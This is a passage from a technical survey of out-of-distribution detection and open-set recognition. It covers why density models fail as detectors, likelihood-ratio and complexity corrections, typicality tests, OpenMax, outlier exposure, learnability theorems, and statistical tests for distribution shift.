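Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with normal data from N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD data from N(2, 1). Suppose an engineer models the normal data as N(μ, 1) and chooses μ. The true density, with μ = 0, gives inputs at −2 and 2 the same score. But the ratio of the OOD density to the normal density is e^(2x − 2), which is 7.4 at 2 and 0.002 at −2, so an input at −2 is almost certainly normal. The next table shows how the choice of μ affects detection.

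| Model mean μ | Relative entropy from the true density (nats) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 |

A perfect density model can be a worse detector than one that fits the normal data badly. The ranking improves as μ moves away from the OOD data, and the ideal μ is minus infinity, where the fit to the normal data is infinitely bad. The models with means of −1 and 1 fit the normal data equally badly, but the first detects well and the second does no better than chance. These results would be swapped if the OOD data came from N(−2, 1), so an engineer who knows only the normal data cannot tell which error in μ would help.

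A density model can also have the wrong level of detail for anomaly detection. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model of the breeds gives every dog a lower likelihood than every cat. A cruder model that only distinguishes dogs from cats would be better for detecting other species.

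*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can be guaranteed to beat chance without an assumption about which OOD distributions matter. In the example, a detector that flags large values of x has an AUROC of 0.921 for data from N(2, 1) but 0.079 for data from N(−2, 1).

### Whether the model or the score is at fault

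Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath nevertheless attribute the failures on image datasets to poor density estimates. According to Le Lan and Dinh, this conclusion assumes that the distributions of normal and OOD images never overlap. Under that assumption, house numbers cannot occur in the distribution behind CIFAR-10, so their true density is zero and a model that gives them a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere. This shows that the true density need not be zero, but not that it is high.

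There is good evidence that the models do make mistakes. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2020) found that flows learn general properties of images, such as how neighbouring pixels relate, rather than what is specific to their training set. They improved detection by changing the flow's layers to favour the content of images.

Poor estimates do not seem to be the whole problem, however, because models that fit the normal data better do not always detect better. Li and colleagues trained RealNVP flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. Detection improved with fit at first, then got worse. They also took the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance, using features from an ImageNet classifier, and gradually replaced its covariance matrix with one that treats all directions alike.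 The fit to normal features got steadily worse, while detection of the new classes in ImageNet-OOD got steadily better.

They also tested a diffusion transformer, a more modern image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to an image and used the model's error in removing it as the score. With a transformer trained on ImageNet, this score worked reasonably well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist but failed badly on textures. The transformer often reconstructed noisy textures accurately despite never having trained on them, so accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an image is familiar.

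None of these models is perfect, so a far better one might still give house numbers and textures low densities. But the one-dimensional example uses the true density, with no estimation error, and it still does worse than the ratio. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a different test based on the same kind of model worked well, and cautions that a failed likelihood test doesn't necessarily mean the model is faulty.

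### Comparing with a background model

One repair supplies a substitute for the missing distribution. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train two density models with the same structure, one on the normal data and one on copies in which they have randomly replaced some of the values, usually 10 to 20 per cent. The replacements destroy meaningful patterns but preserve general statistics, such as how much of an image is black. The score is

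log p(x) − log p_background(x),

and a low value raises the alarm.

The idea came from work on bacterial DNA, which is written in the letters A, C, G and T. A model trained on ten known classes of bacteria gave densities that depended heavily on a sequence's share of G and C, which can be similar in very different bacteria. The test used fragments of 250 letters from 60 classes that scientists discovered after 2016. The density alone had an AUROC of 0.626, an ensemble of 20 classifiers had 0.695, and the ratio had 0.755. Bacteria genetically further from the known classes were easier to detect.

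The gains on images were much larger. For a model trained on images of clothing and tested on handwritten digits, AUROC rose from 0.089 to 0.994, because the ratio cancelled the effect of the large black areas around the digits. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.930.

The method assumes that an input consists of independent background and meaningful parts, and that both models describe the background equally well. OOD inputs must differ in the meaningful part. If only the background differs, as with a familiar object in fog, the ratio may cancel the evidence the detector needs. Ren and colleagues also used other OOD data to choose the amount of replacement, though they report that simulated data can be used instead.

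### Correcting for complexity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, use an ordinary image compressor, such as PNG, in place of a second trained model. They found that the densities from models of CIFAR-10 fell almost in step as images became harder to compress, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Their score is

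S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the size of the compressed image, with both terms in bits per dimension. A high value raises the alarm. Suppose a familiar photograph needs 3.5 bits under the model and 5 under the compressor, while a house number needs 2.4 and 3. The scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number now looks stranger, although its density is higher.

The correction follows from the formula for the average likelihood of OOD data. If the compressor were ideal for those data, L would average H(Q), and subtracting L would leave only the relative entropy D(Q‖P). Real compressors need more bits than H(Q), so the correction is rough.

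The table gives AUROC for two models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Glow, density | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.599 | 0.870 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
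| Held-out CIFAR-10 | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well when the OOD images are much simpler than the training data, and poorly when they are other everyday photographs. Even the AUROC of 0.736 for CIFAR-100 overstates how well the correction works, because Serrà and colleagues compared the test images with the model's training images. By that comparison, even new CIFAR-10 photographs look slightly unfamiliar, with an AUROC of 0.618. The score uses a general-purpose compressor to approximate the OOD distribution, and that approximation is doubtful when normal and OOD images have similar textures and differ only in what they show.

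*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that complexity has a similarly strong effect in diffusion models. It proposes a corrected likelihood ratio for them that performs comparably to the best methods based on other generative models.

### Testing for typicality

A typicality test flags inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply it to a batch of M inputs. They raise the alarm if

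|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H| > ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training set. To set ε, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out normal data and choose a value that 99 per cent of them stay below. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the test rejects the origin and accepts points about 31.6 away from it.

With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 per cent of two-image batches of house numbers and every ten-image batch, and it wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of normal batches. But it flagged only about 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images per batch. A PixelCNN trained on clothing gave images of letters almost the same range of densities as clothing, and the test flagged 1 per cent of 25-image batches of letters. With a Glow model of faces, the average for CIFAR images was closer to H than the average for new faces, so no value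 of ε could have separated them.

The test assumes that OOD inputs have a different average log-density from normal ones and that a batch comes from a single source. A batch that mixes very simple images with very complex ones could have a normal average log-density. The test is much weaker for single inputs.

Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on which property one measures. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 is about 31.6 from the origin, as typical samples are, so it passes the test. But its average coordinate is 1, whereas the average for real samples is rarely more than 0.1 from zero. The origin would pass a test based on the average coordinate, even though its distance of zero is far from that of real samples. Le Lan and Dinh add that typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it is computed from the density.

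An earlier fix, WAIC, trains several density models and lowers an input's score when they disagree. Other researchers got poor results with it. Ren and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.221 when they tested models trained on images of clothing with images of digits, and Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce WAIC's published results.

### Looking beyond a single likelihood

*Resultant* (2024) still described the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) continues the work on flows using entropy, but other recent papers have turned to evidence that a single likelihood leaves out.

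*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses the fact that a flow maps each normal image to noise. One image becomes thousands of noise values, so a single image is enough to test whether the values look like draws from a standard Gaussian. Such a test can reject both the origin and the point whose coordinates all equal 1, because neither has the right spread of values. The approach assumes that OOD images map to abnormal noise, but some may not. Nalisnick and colleagues had tried a cruder check that measured only the noise's distance from the origin. It flagged 35 per cent of batches of 25 house-number images when the model was trained on CIFAR-10, and no batches of handwritten digits when the model was trained on images of clothing.

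*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) collects several statistics from a diffusion model's denoising steps to try to detect a shift and identify its kind. It cites recent theorems that OOD detection is not learnable in general without assumptions about the distributions.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that likelihood ratios, complexity corrections and typicality tests all reduce a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that computes exact probabilities, and keeps the likelihoods from all the circuit's nodes instead of only the final one. It can therefore distinguish between two batches with the same overall likelihood. Like the 2019 typicality test, the method evaluates batches, so it can detect that a camera's pictures have changed but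 can't identify which picture to reject.

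## Recognising classes the model was never taught

Open-set recognition is classification in which some inputs may belong to classes that were absent from training. The classifier has to label inputs from known classes correctly and mark all others as "unknown". A density model can at best detect the unknown inputs, because it does not assign class labels.

The reject option can't recognise classes the model was never taught, because it assumes a complete list of classes. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, point out that a detector that treats all normal data as a single class doesn't distinguish between the known classes.

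Geng and colleagues also distinguish known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are things developers can collect as negative examples, such as pictures of empty backgrounds, and an extra "unknown" class can cover them. Unknown unknowns are things developers have no information about, and open-set methods are mainly meant for these.

### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues started from the support vector machine, which puts no limit on how far a label extends from the training examples. Adding classes doesn't help, because a linear classifier with ten classes still divides up the whole space, and some of the regions are unbounded.

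They call the region far from all known data open space, and measure how much of it a classifier claims for a class. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier gives the label and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

where S is a large ball containing the training examples of the class, and O is the open space inside it. The risk is therefore the share of the labelled volume that lies far from any example.

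Suppose the data are points in a plane, every dog lies in a disc of radius 1, and the classifier labels one half of the plane "dog". If S has a radius of 10, the area labelled "dog" within S is 50π and the disc covers π of it, so the open space risk is 98 per cent. With a radius of 100, the risk is 99.98 per cent.

A classifier could bring this risk to zero by rejecting everything. Scheirer and colleagues therefore define open-set recognition as minimising

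R_O(f) + λ R_E(f),

where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two. Their own method, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and gives the label only to inputs between them. This removes most of the labelled space but not all of it, because a slab is still endless in the directions parallel to its faces. In the example, a slab of width 2 has an open space risk of about 99 per cent at a radius of 100.

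The formula has the same weakness that Le Lan and Dinh found in densities. Volume depends on the coordinates, so changing how the data are recorded changes the risk. Scheirer and colleagues present the formula as only one possible definition. It does not specify the space in which to measure distance, and that choice matters a great deal for a neural network.

### OpenMax

In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult (2016) measured distance between lists of logits, which they call activation vectors. They reasoned that a known object produces a regular pattern of logits across all the classes. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. An image that scores high on "hammerhead" without the rest of this pattern is suspect.

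OpenMax replaces the softmax formula in a trained network. Its first two steps use the training data, and the others apply to each new input.

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training examples that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far those examples lie from their average, and fit a Weibull curve to the largest distances (the largest 20 in their experiments). Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, supports this choice of curve. It gives the probability that an input at distance d is an outlier for the class, w(d) = 1 − e^(−(d/s)^k), where s and k are the fitted scale and shape. The full version also shifts the distances by a fitted constant.
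3. Rank the classes by logit. From the class in place i among the top α, remove a share of the logit equal to w(d) × (α − i)/α, so that higher-ranked classes can lose more.
4. Add up everything removed and make it the logit of a new class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the new one. Reject the input if "unknown" wins or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose a network has three classes, whose average activation vectors are (8, 4, 0) for cats, (4, 8, 0) for dogs and (0, 0, 8) for trucks. α is 3, and s and k are both 4 for every class. The network receives a photograph of a cat and one of an aeroplane.

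| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax for "cat" | Distance from cat average | OpenMax for "cat" | OpenMax for "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 7, 4, 1 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 0.98 | 0.004 |
| Aeroplane | 6, 0, 3 | 0.95 | 5.4 | 0.06 | 0.88 |

Softmax gives both pictures the same confidence. But the aeroplane lacks the dog-like response that goes with a real cat, so it lies 5.4 from the cat average and has an outlier probability of 0.96. "Cat" ranks first, so its logit is reduced by two thirds of that probability, from 6 to 2.15. "Truck" ranks second and has an outlier probability of almost 1, so its logit is reduced by a third, from 3 to 2. "Dog" ranks third and loses nothing. The amounts removed, 3.85 and 1, are added to give "unknown" a logit of 4.85, more than twice that of any known class.

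Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network that classified about 57 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. They used 50,000 images from known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes absent from the network's training data, and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns built to get a high score for some class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, and 9,847 more than the network with no threshold. In one example, softmax gave a fooling image a probability of 1.0 for "baseball", and OpenMax gave it 0.

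Bendale and Boult also proved that a threshold on the "unknown" probability limits open space risk. The proof applies to distances between activation vectors, not between images. If an unknown object produces nearly the same activation vector as a known one, as dogs did in Li and colleagues' network trained on cats, it is not in open space and OpenMax will accept it. Bendale and Boult expected this for an unfamiliar shark or large fish, so they also kept the threshold on the highest probability. They needed a sample of unknown images to choose the threshold, α and the number of distances to fit.

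In *Learning and the Unknown* (2019), Boult et al. credit open-set algorithms with provable bounds on the risk from unknown classes, but judge the existing techniques "genuinely insufficient", especially for deep networks. They also argue that rejecting uncertain inputs is not enough, because the system may not be uncertain about an unknown input.

### Accuracy on known classes as a predictor

Many later methods were more elaborate than OpenMax. Some generated artificial examples of unknown classes, and others learned reference points meant to represent everything outside a given class. Papers on most of these methods reported large gains over the softmax baseline. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that much of this progress may not have come from the methods themselves.

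"Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?" compared three methods on standard benchmarks, where a network learns some classes of a collection and has to reject the others. Accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC for rejecting the unknown ones. The paper then improved only the ordinary classifier, with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images, and softened labels. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unknown, this raised the AUROC of the softmax baseline from 0.577 to 0.827, compared with 0.793 for the best published method. Using the maximum logit instead of softmax brought the baseline to 0.830, and it beat all earlier results on four of the six benchmarks. When a leading rival received the same improved training, the average difference between the two was 0.0003.

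Earlier papers often did not report accuracy on known classes, so readers could not tell how much of a gain came from the open-set method and how much from a better classifier.

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unknown classes. A calibrated network is right 80 per cent of the time when it gives a probability of 80 per cent. More accurate networks should be better calibrated, so their low confidence should be a better sign of trouble. This explanation seems incomplete, because calibration concerns only inputs from the training distribution. A perfectly calibrated cat-dog classifier could still give an aeroplane any probability of being a cat. *BackMix* (2025) offers a more concrete explanation. Classifiers learn to associate objects with their usual backgrounds, and breaking those associations in training improved the detection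 of unknown classes. On this view, good classifiers attend to the object itself, so an unknown object in a familiar setting is less likely to mislead them.

Vaze and colleagues also changed how researchers choose the unknown classes. The usual measure of difficulty was Scheirer and colleagues' "openness",

1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)),

where the target classes are those to be recognised. It depends only on how many classes there are. With 1,000 known classes, going from 1,000 unknown classes to 10,000 raises openness from 0.18 to 0.59, but it reduced AUROC by only about 0.006. Replacing unknown classes that were distant from the known ones with similar ones cost 0.05 to 0.06. For birds, Vaze and colleagues measured similarity from 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.883 on the species least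 like the known ones and 0.793 on the more similar species. These tests became the Semantic Shift Benchmark, the source of SSB-hard.

The link with accuracy was weaker on ImageNet, where the correlation across different kinds of network was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for distant ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99. In later comparisons, Li and colleagues and *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that the link is even weaker at high accuracies.

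Two applications from 2026 show how far a model's accuracy on known classes still indicates how well it recognises unknown ones. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) tested a weak classifier, which named the type of an epileptic seizure correctly in 55 to 74 per cent of cases. Its AUROC for unknown types was 0.64 with the energy score and 0.55 with softmax, which the paper attributes partly to the classifier. *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026) tested two networks that recognised individual cows from their muzzles with accuracies of 99.5 and 99.9 per cent. At a threshold that let through one unknown cow in a thousand, they identified 93.6 and 96.1 per cent of the known ones. The more accurate network also did better at this threshold, but its lead was 2.5 percentage points, compared with only 0.4 in accuracy.

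AUROC can hide a weak classifier, because it does not measure whether accepted inputs get the right label. *SmoothOperator* (2026), a paper on telling apart closely related classes, therefore uses the open-set classification rate (OSCR). At each threshold, OSCR compares the share of known inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly with the share of unknown inputs it accepts. The seizure classifier is less usable than its AUROC of 0.64 may suggest. When the threshold lets through 5 per cent of unknown seizures, the system accepts and correctly labels only 17.5 per cent of the known ones.

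### Outlier exposure on small and large benchmarks

Research on OOD detection and research on open-set recognition had mostly proceeded separately, although the methods from each field can be used in the other. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from both fields on both kinds of test. Methods that did well on one usually did well on the other. The maximum logit and energy were the most reliable scores. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scores' sensitivity to the length of the feature vector.

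Outlier exposure trains the network to give every class equal probability on a collection of outlier images. It was far ahead of the other training methods on the small benchmarks but lost its lead on large ones. The table gives average AUROC with the maximum logit as the score.

| Test | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | Outlier images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against six other collections | 0.944 | 0.986 | 300,000 random images |
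| Four small open-set benchmarks | 0.903 | 0.936 | 300,000 random images |
| New classes, large benchmarks | 0.841 | 0.808 | Places (scenes) |
| New classes, large benchmarks | 0.841 | 0.711 | YFCC15M (web photographs) |
| Altered images of ImageNet classes | 0.773 | 0.712 | Places |
| Altered images of ImageNet classes | 0.773 | 0.731 | YFCC15M |

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues identified each test image's nearest neighbours among the normal and outlier training images. On the small benchmarks, the neighbours of an OOD image were usually training outliers, so the network had in effect already trained on images like those in the test. This was often not the case on the large benchmarks, and detection got worse as the distance between the outlier images and the test images grew.

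With scene photographs as outliers, AUROC on ImageNet's distant new classes rose from 0.803 to 0.824, a gain that is not visible in the averages. The losses were on birds, cars and aircraft, where scene photographs probably teach a network little about unknown classes such as a new species of sparrow. The last two rows of the table deserve less weight than the others because they reward a detector for flagging drawings and blurred pictures of known objects, which many users would rather have classified.

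This explanation fits the results of Lee and Kang and of OpenOOD v1.5, where outliers helped mainly when they resembled the test images. No method has since become the standard approach that outlier exposure once seemed to be. The largest improvements have come from pretraining on more data, which turns unknown classes into known ones instead of detecting them.

Models that match images to text have no fixed list of classes, so the boundary between known and unknown is blurred. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 37 such models on 560 concepts in seven categories. Newer models did not necessarily recognise more of the concepts, and a model with a better overall result could be worse in some categories. An upgraded model may therefore fail on some concepts that the old one recognised, even if it recognises more overall.

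### What no algorithm can guarantee

The experiments leave open whether a better algorithm could work for every kind of unknown input. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat this as a question in learning theory. An algorithm receives n labelled examples from a normal distribution and none from the OOD distribution. It returns a classifier h, which may answer "unknown". The risk of h is

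R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h),

where R_in is its average loss on normal inputs, R_out its average loss on OOD inputs, and α the share of inputs in use that are OOD.

A domain is a pairing of a normal distribution with an OOD one. Detection is learnable for a set of domains if a single algorithm A satisfies

E[R_α(A(S))] − inf_h R_α(h) ≤ ε(n)

for every domain in the set and every α. Here S is the training sample, the infimum is the lowest risk that the available classifiers can approach, and ε(n) must shrink to zero as n grows. The algorithm thus has to come close to the best possible result at a guaranteed rate, although its data contain no trace of the OOD distribution or of α.

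When normal and OOD inputs overlap, no algorithm can guarantee finding the best classifier from normal training data alone. Suppose normal inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 2, and OOD inputs evenly over the interval from 1 to 3. Half of each group falls between 1 and 2. If one input in ten is OOD, the best classifier accepts inputs in that range and misclassifies 5 per cent of all inputs. If nine in ten are OOD, the best classifier rejects inputs in that range, again with 5 per cent errors. The training data contain only normal inputs and look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which classifier to return.

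Fang and colleagues express this as a condition that every learnable case must meet,

inf_h R_α(h) = (1 − α) inf_h R_in(h) + α inf_h R_out(h).

In words, the classifiers must be able to do as well on both kinds of input at once as they could on each separately. In the example, accepting everything is perfect for normal inputs and rejecting everything is perfect for OOD inputs, so the right side is zero. The left side is 0.05, so the condition fails. Therefore, if every domain is possible, detection is not learnable for any set of classifiers that differ in what they reject.

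They also prove similar results for AUROC, which does not depend on α. The previous section's example shows why, since OOD data from N(2, 1) and from N(−2, 1) call for opposite rankings of the same inputs.

Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, which shows that out-of-distribution detection can be unlearnable even when the distributions do not overlap at all. It applies when every input would be rejected by at least one available classifier, the classifiers can accept infinitely many inputs, and their VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way, and a finite value normally guarantees that ordinary classification is learnable. Neural networks of a fixed size typically have a finite VC dimension.

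They also found conditions under which learning is possible:

- The distributions don't overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough. Digital images are finite in number, but there are about 10^7398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so this guarantee has little practical force.
- The inputs are bounded, only finitely many normal distributions can occur, and for each of them one classifier comes close to the best result on it and on every OOD distribution that may accompany it. Fang and colleagues call this compatibility, and here it is necessary as well as sufficient.
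- An equal mixture of normal and OOD inputs has a density between fixed limits over a finite region, and some classifier of limited complexity makes no errors.
- The normal and OOD inputs are at least some fixed distance apart within a closed, bounded space. A nearest-neighbour detector then works, provided that the known classes are themselves learnable.

The last condition describes far-OOD inputs, such as digits shown to an animal classifier. Near-OOD inputs may overlap with normal ones, and Fang and colleagues leave a theory of that case as an open question.

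### Letting the required sample depend on the distribution

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) argues that these results are more pessimistic than practice warrants. Fang and colleagues' definition is uniform, meaning that for a given accuracy, one sample size must suffice for every domain. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm can draw as many normal examples as it needs, provided it eventually stops, and that number can depend on the unknown distribution.

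The difference is easiest to see when OOD inputs are always more than τ away from normal ones and the algorithm is given τ. It can then accept everything within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, so it can only err by rejecting a normal one.

Suppose the normal inputs form 100 equally common clusters, far apart from each other. After 500 examples, the chance that a new normal input comes from a cluster not yet seen is 0.99^500, or 0.7 per cent. With 10,000 clusters it is 95 per cent. No single sample size works for every number of clusters, so detection is not uniformly learnable, but for any particular number some sample size is enough. The algorithm can also check whether it has enough examples by counting how many fresh normal ones it would reject.

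The table summarises their results for inputs described by two or more numbers. In every row, normal and OOD inputs do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Sample size may depend on the distribution | One sample size for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | Impossible | Impossible |
| A known minimum distance between them | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum width |
| A smooth density for the normal or the OOD inputs, with known limits on how fast it changes | Possible | Possible if the normal region has a known maximum width |
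| A convex normal region | Impossible | Impossible |
| A convex normal region and a density for normal inputs | Possible | Impossible |

The third row extends the theory to some near-OOD inputs. If the OOD density is smooth and zero throughout the normal region, it must be low just outside that region, so the algorithm can safely accept a small ball around each example. If the normal density is smooth instead, most normal inputs lie well away from the OOD ones, and the algorithm can estimate the normal density and accept only the regions where it is high.

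The algorithm can accept everything between its training examples if the region is convex, meaning it has no holes or dents. This method fails if nearly all normal inputs lie exactly on the edge of a circle. Any finite set of training examples on the edge forms a polygon inside the circle, and a new point on the edge almost always falls outside it. This cannot happen if the distribution of inputs has a density, because the edge then has zero probability.

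The result in the first row is stronger than Fang and colleagues' second impossibility result because it covers both kinds of learnability and any set of classifiers. A finite sample leaves gaps, and infinitely many pairs of distributions are consistent with the sample, including some with OOD inputs in those gaps. An algorithm that allows for all of these pairs has to reject most normal inputs too. Garov and Chaudhuri show that no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below α(1 − α). If one input in ten is OOD, this bound is 0.09, while a system that accepts every input without a detector has a risk of 0.10.

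The same proof refutes a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if some available classifier makes no errors and the set of classifiers has a finite VC dimension. The counterexample uses classifiers that each accept every number from 0 to 1 except a single number. This set has a VC dimension of 1, which makes it about as simple as a useful set of classifiers can be.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind. That is plausible for house numbers shown to an animal classifier, but the guarantees hold only if the algorithm is given τ, or the limits on the density, in advance. τ cannot be estimated from normal data, because it depends on where the unknown inputs will be. For features learned by a network, τ may well be zero, as it was for the dogs and cats. The number of training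 examples needed can also grow exponentially with the number of features, so even if τ is known, it may be impossible to collect enough of them.

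## Testing a stream of data for distribution shift

A detection score that works poorly on single inputs can still reveal a change when averaged over many. Suppose that the scores of normal inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a dirty camera lens raises the mean to 0.5. A threshold that accepts 95 per cent of normal inputs flags only about 13 per cent of the new ones, so checking images one at a time will reveal little. But the average of 100 normal scores is rarely more than 0.2 from zero, while the average of 100 new scores will be close to 0.5.

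### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test checks whether two batches of data could have come from the same distribution. Statisticians have good tests of this kind for single numbers, but an image has thousands of pixel values. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared ways to bridge the gap. Their basic procedure has four steps:

1. Take a batch of normal inputs that the network did not train on, and a batch of new inputs.
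2. Reduce each input to a short list of numbers.
3. For each number in the list, run a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. This finds the value z at which the share of inputs below z differs most between the batches, and converts that difference into a p-value.
4. Divide the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, and report a shift if any p-value is below the result. With ten numbers and a rate of 5 per cent, the limit is 0.005.

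They also tried a domain classifier, a network trained to tell the old batch from the new one. If it does better than chance on inputs it wasn't trained on, the batches differ.

Rabanser and colleagues tested shifts in handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10). They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, made adversarial changes, and removed images of one class. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of the batch affected. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected for different sizes of the new batch.

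| What the test compares | 10 inputs | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 3 | 36 | 54 | 72 |
| 32 principal components | 11 | 36 | 54 | 63 |
| Softmax probabilities of a classifier | 19 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Predicted labels only | 3 | 22 | 46 | 57 |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

Softmax probabilities did best at every size, probably partly because of the correction in step 4. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a test on raw pixels detects a shift only if at least one p-value is below 0.00002. With ten probabilities, the threshold is 0.005. The correction can't be the whole explanation, because 32 principal components, which summarise the main ways the images vary, did no better than pixels on medium-sized batches. A classifier's outputs also respond to the properties of an image that matter for its label. Earlier work had shown that these outputs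 are sufficient when only the class proportions change, provided that the classifier's errors follow a pattern from which those proportions can be recovered. Rabanser and colleagues found that the outputs work well for many other shifts too. Keeping only the predicted label makes detection worse because it discards changes in confidence.

The number of inputs needed depends on the shift. When the new batch contained only zeros (for CIFAR-10, only the first class), some of them rotated or moved, the softmax test detected the change every time with as few as 20 inputs. When images were removed from one class, it detected the change in 7 per cent of cases with 100 inputs and 70 per cent with 10,000. It detected faint noise in 10 per cent of cases even with 10,000 inputs. Shifts that affected a tenth of the batch were also hard to find, because they barely alter the batch as a whole. Rabanser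 and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit these shifts better.

A detected shift may be harmless. The test detected a difference between MNIST's training and test images, although researchers had assumed the split was random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. In another experiment, the classifier was trained on photographs of objects taken from one side and then given photographs taken from the other. The test detected the change, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

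To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser and colleagues propose labelling the inputs that the domain classifier most confidently assigns to the new batch, then measuring the original classifier's accuracy on them. They needed labels for only a hundredth to a thousandth of the full sample. These inputs are deliberately unrepresentative, so the check may exaggerate the harm when most of the batch has changed less.

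### Certifying accuracy on a new batch, or refusing

Computer scientists have also studied learners that decide for themselves whether they can handle a new batch. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, give the learner labelled training examples and unlabelled new inputs. It must either refuse or accept and return a classifier, subject to two conditions:

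- Soundness: if it accepts, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the new distribution, except with a small probability δ.
- Completeness: if the new inputs come from the training distribution, it accepts, except with probability δ.

Completeness rules out a learner that always refuses. Neither condition assumes anything about how the new inputs are distributed, but the learner does rely on assumptions about their labels.

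A one-dimensional example shows how a learner can certify its accuracy on new, unlabelled inputs. Suppose the correct rule is "positive above some cut-off", and the training data place the cut-off between 2.9 and 3.1. All rules that fit the training data agree outside this interval, called the disagreement region. If 1 per cent of the new inputs fall inside it, any of these rules is wrong on at most 1 per cent of them, however much the distribution has changed. If 30 per cent fall inside, the learner does not certify its accuracy. Unlike a two-sample test, this check can accept a large but harmless shift.

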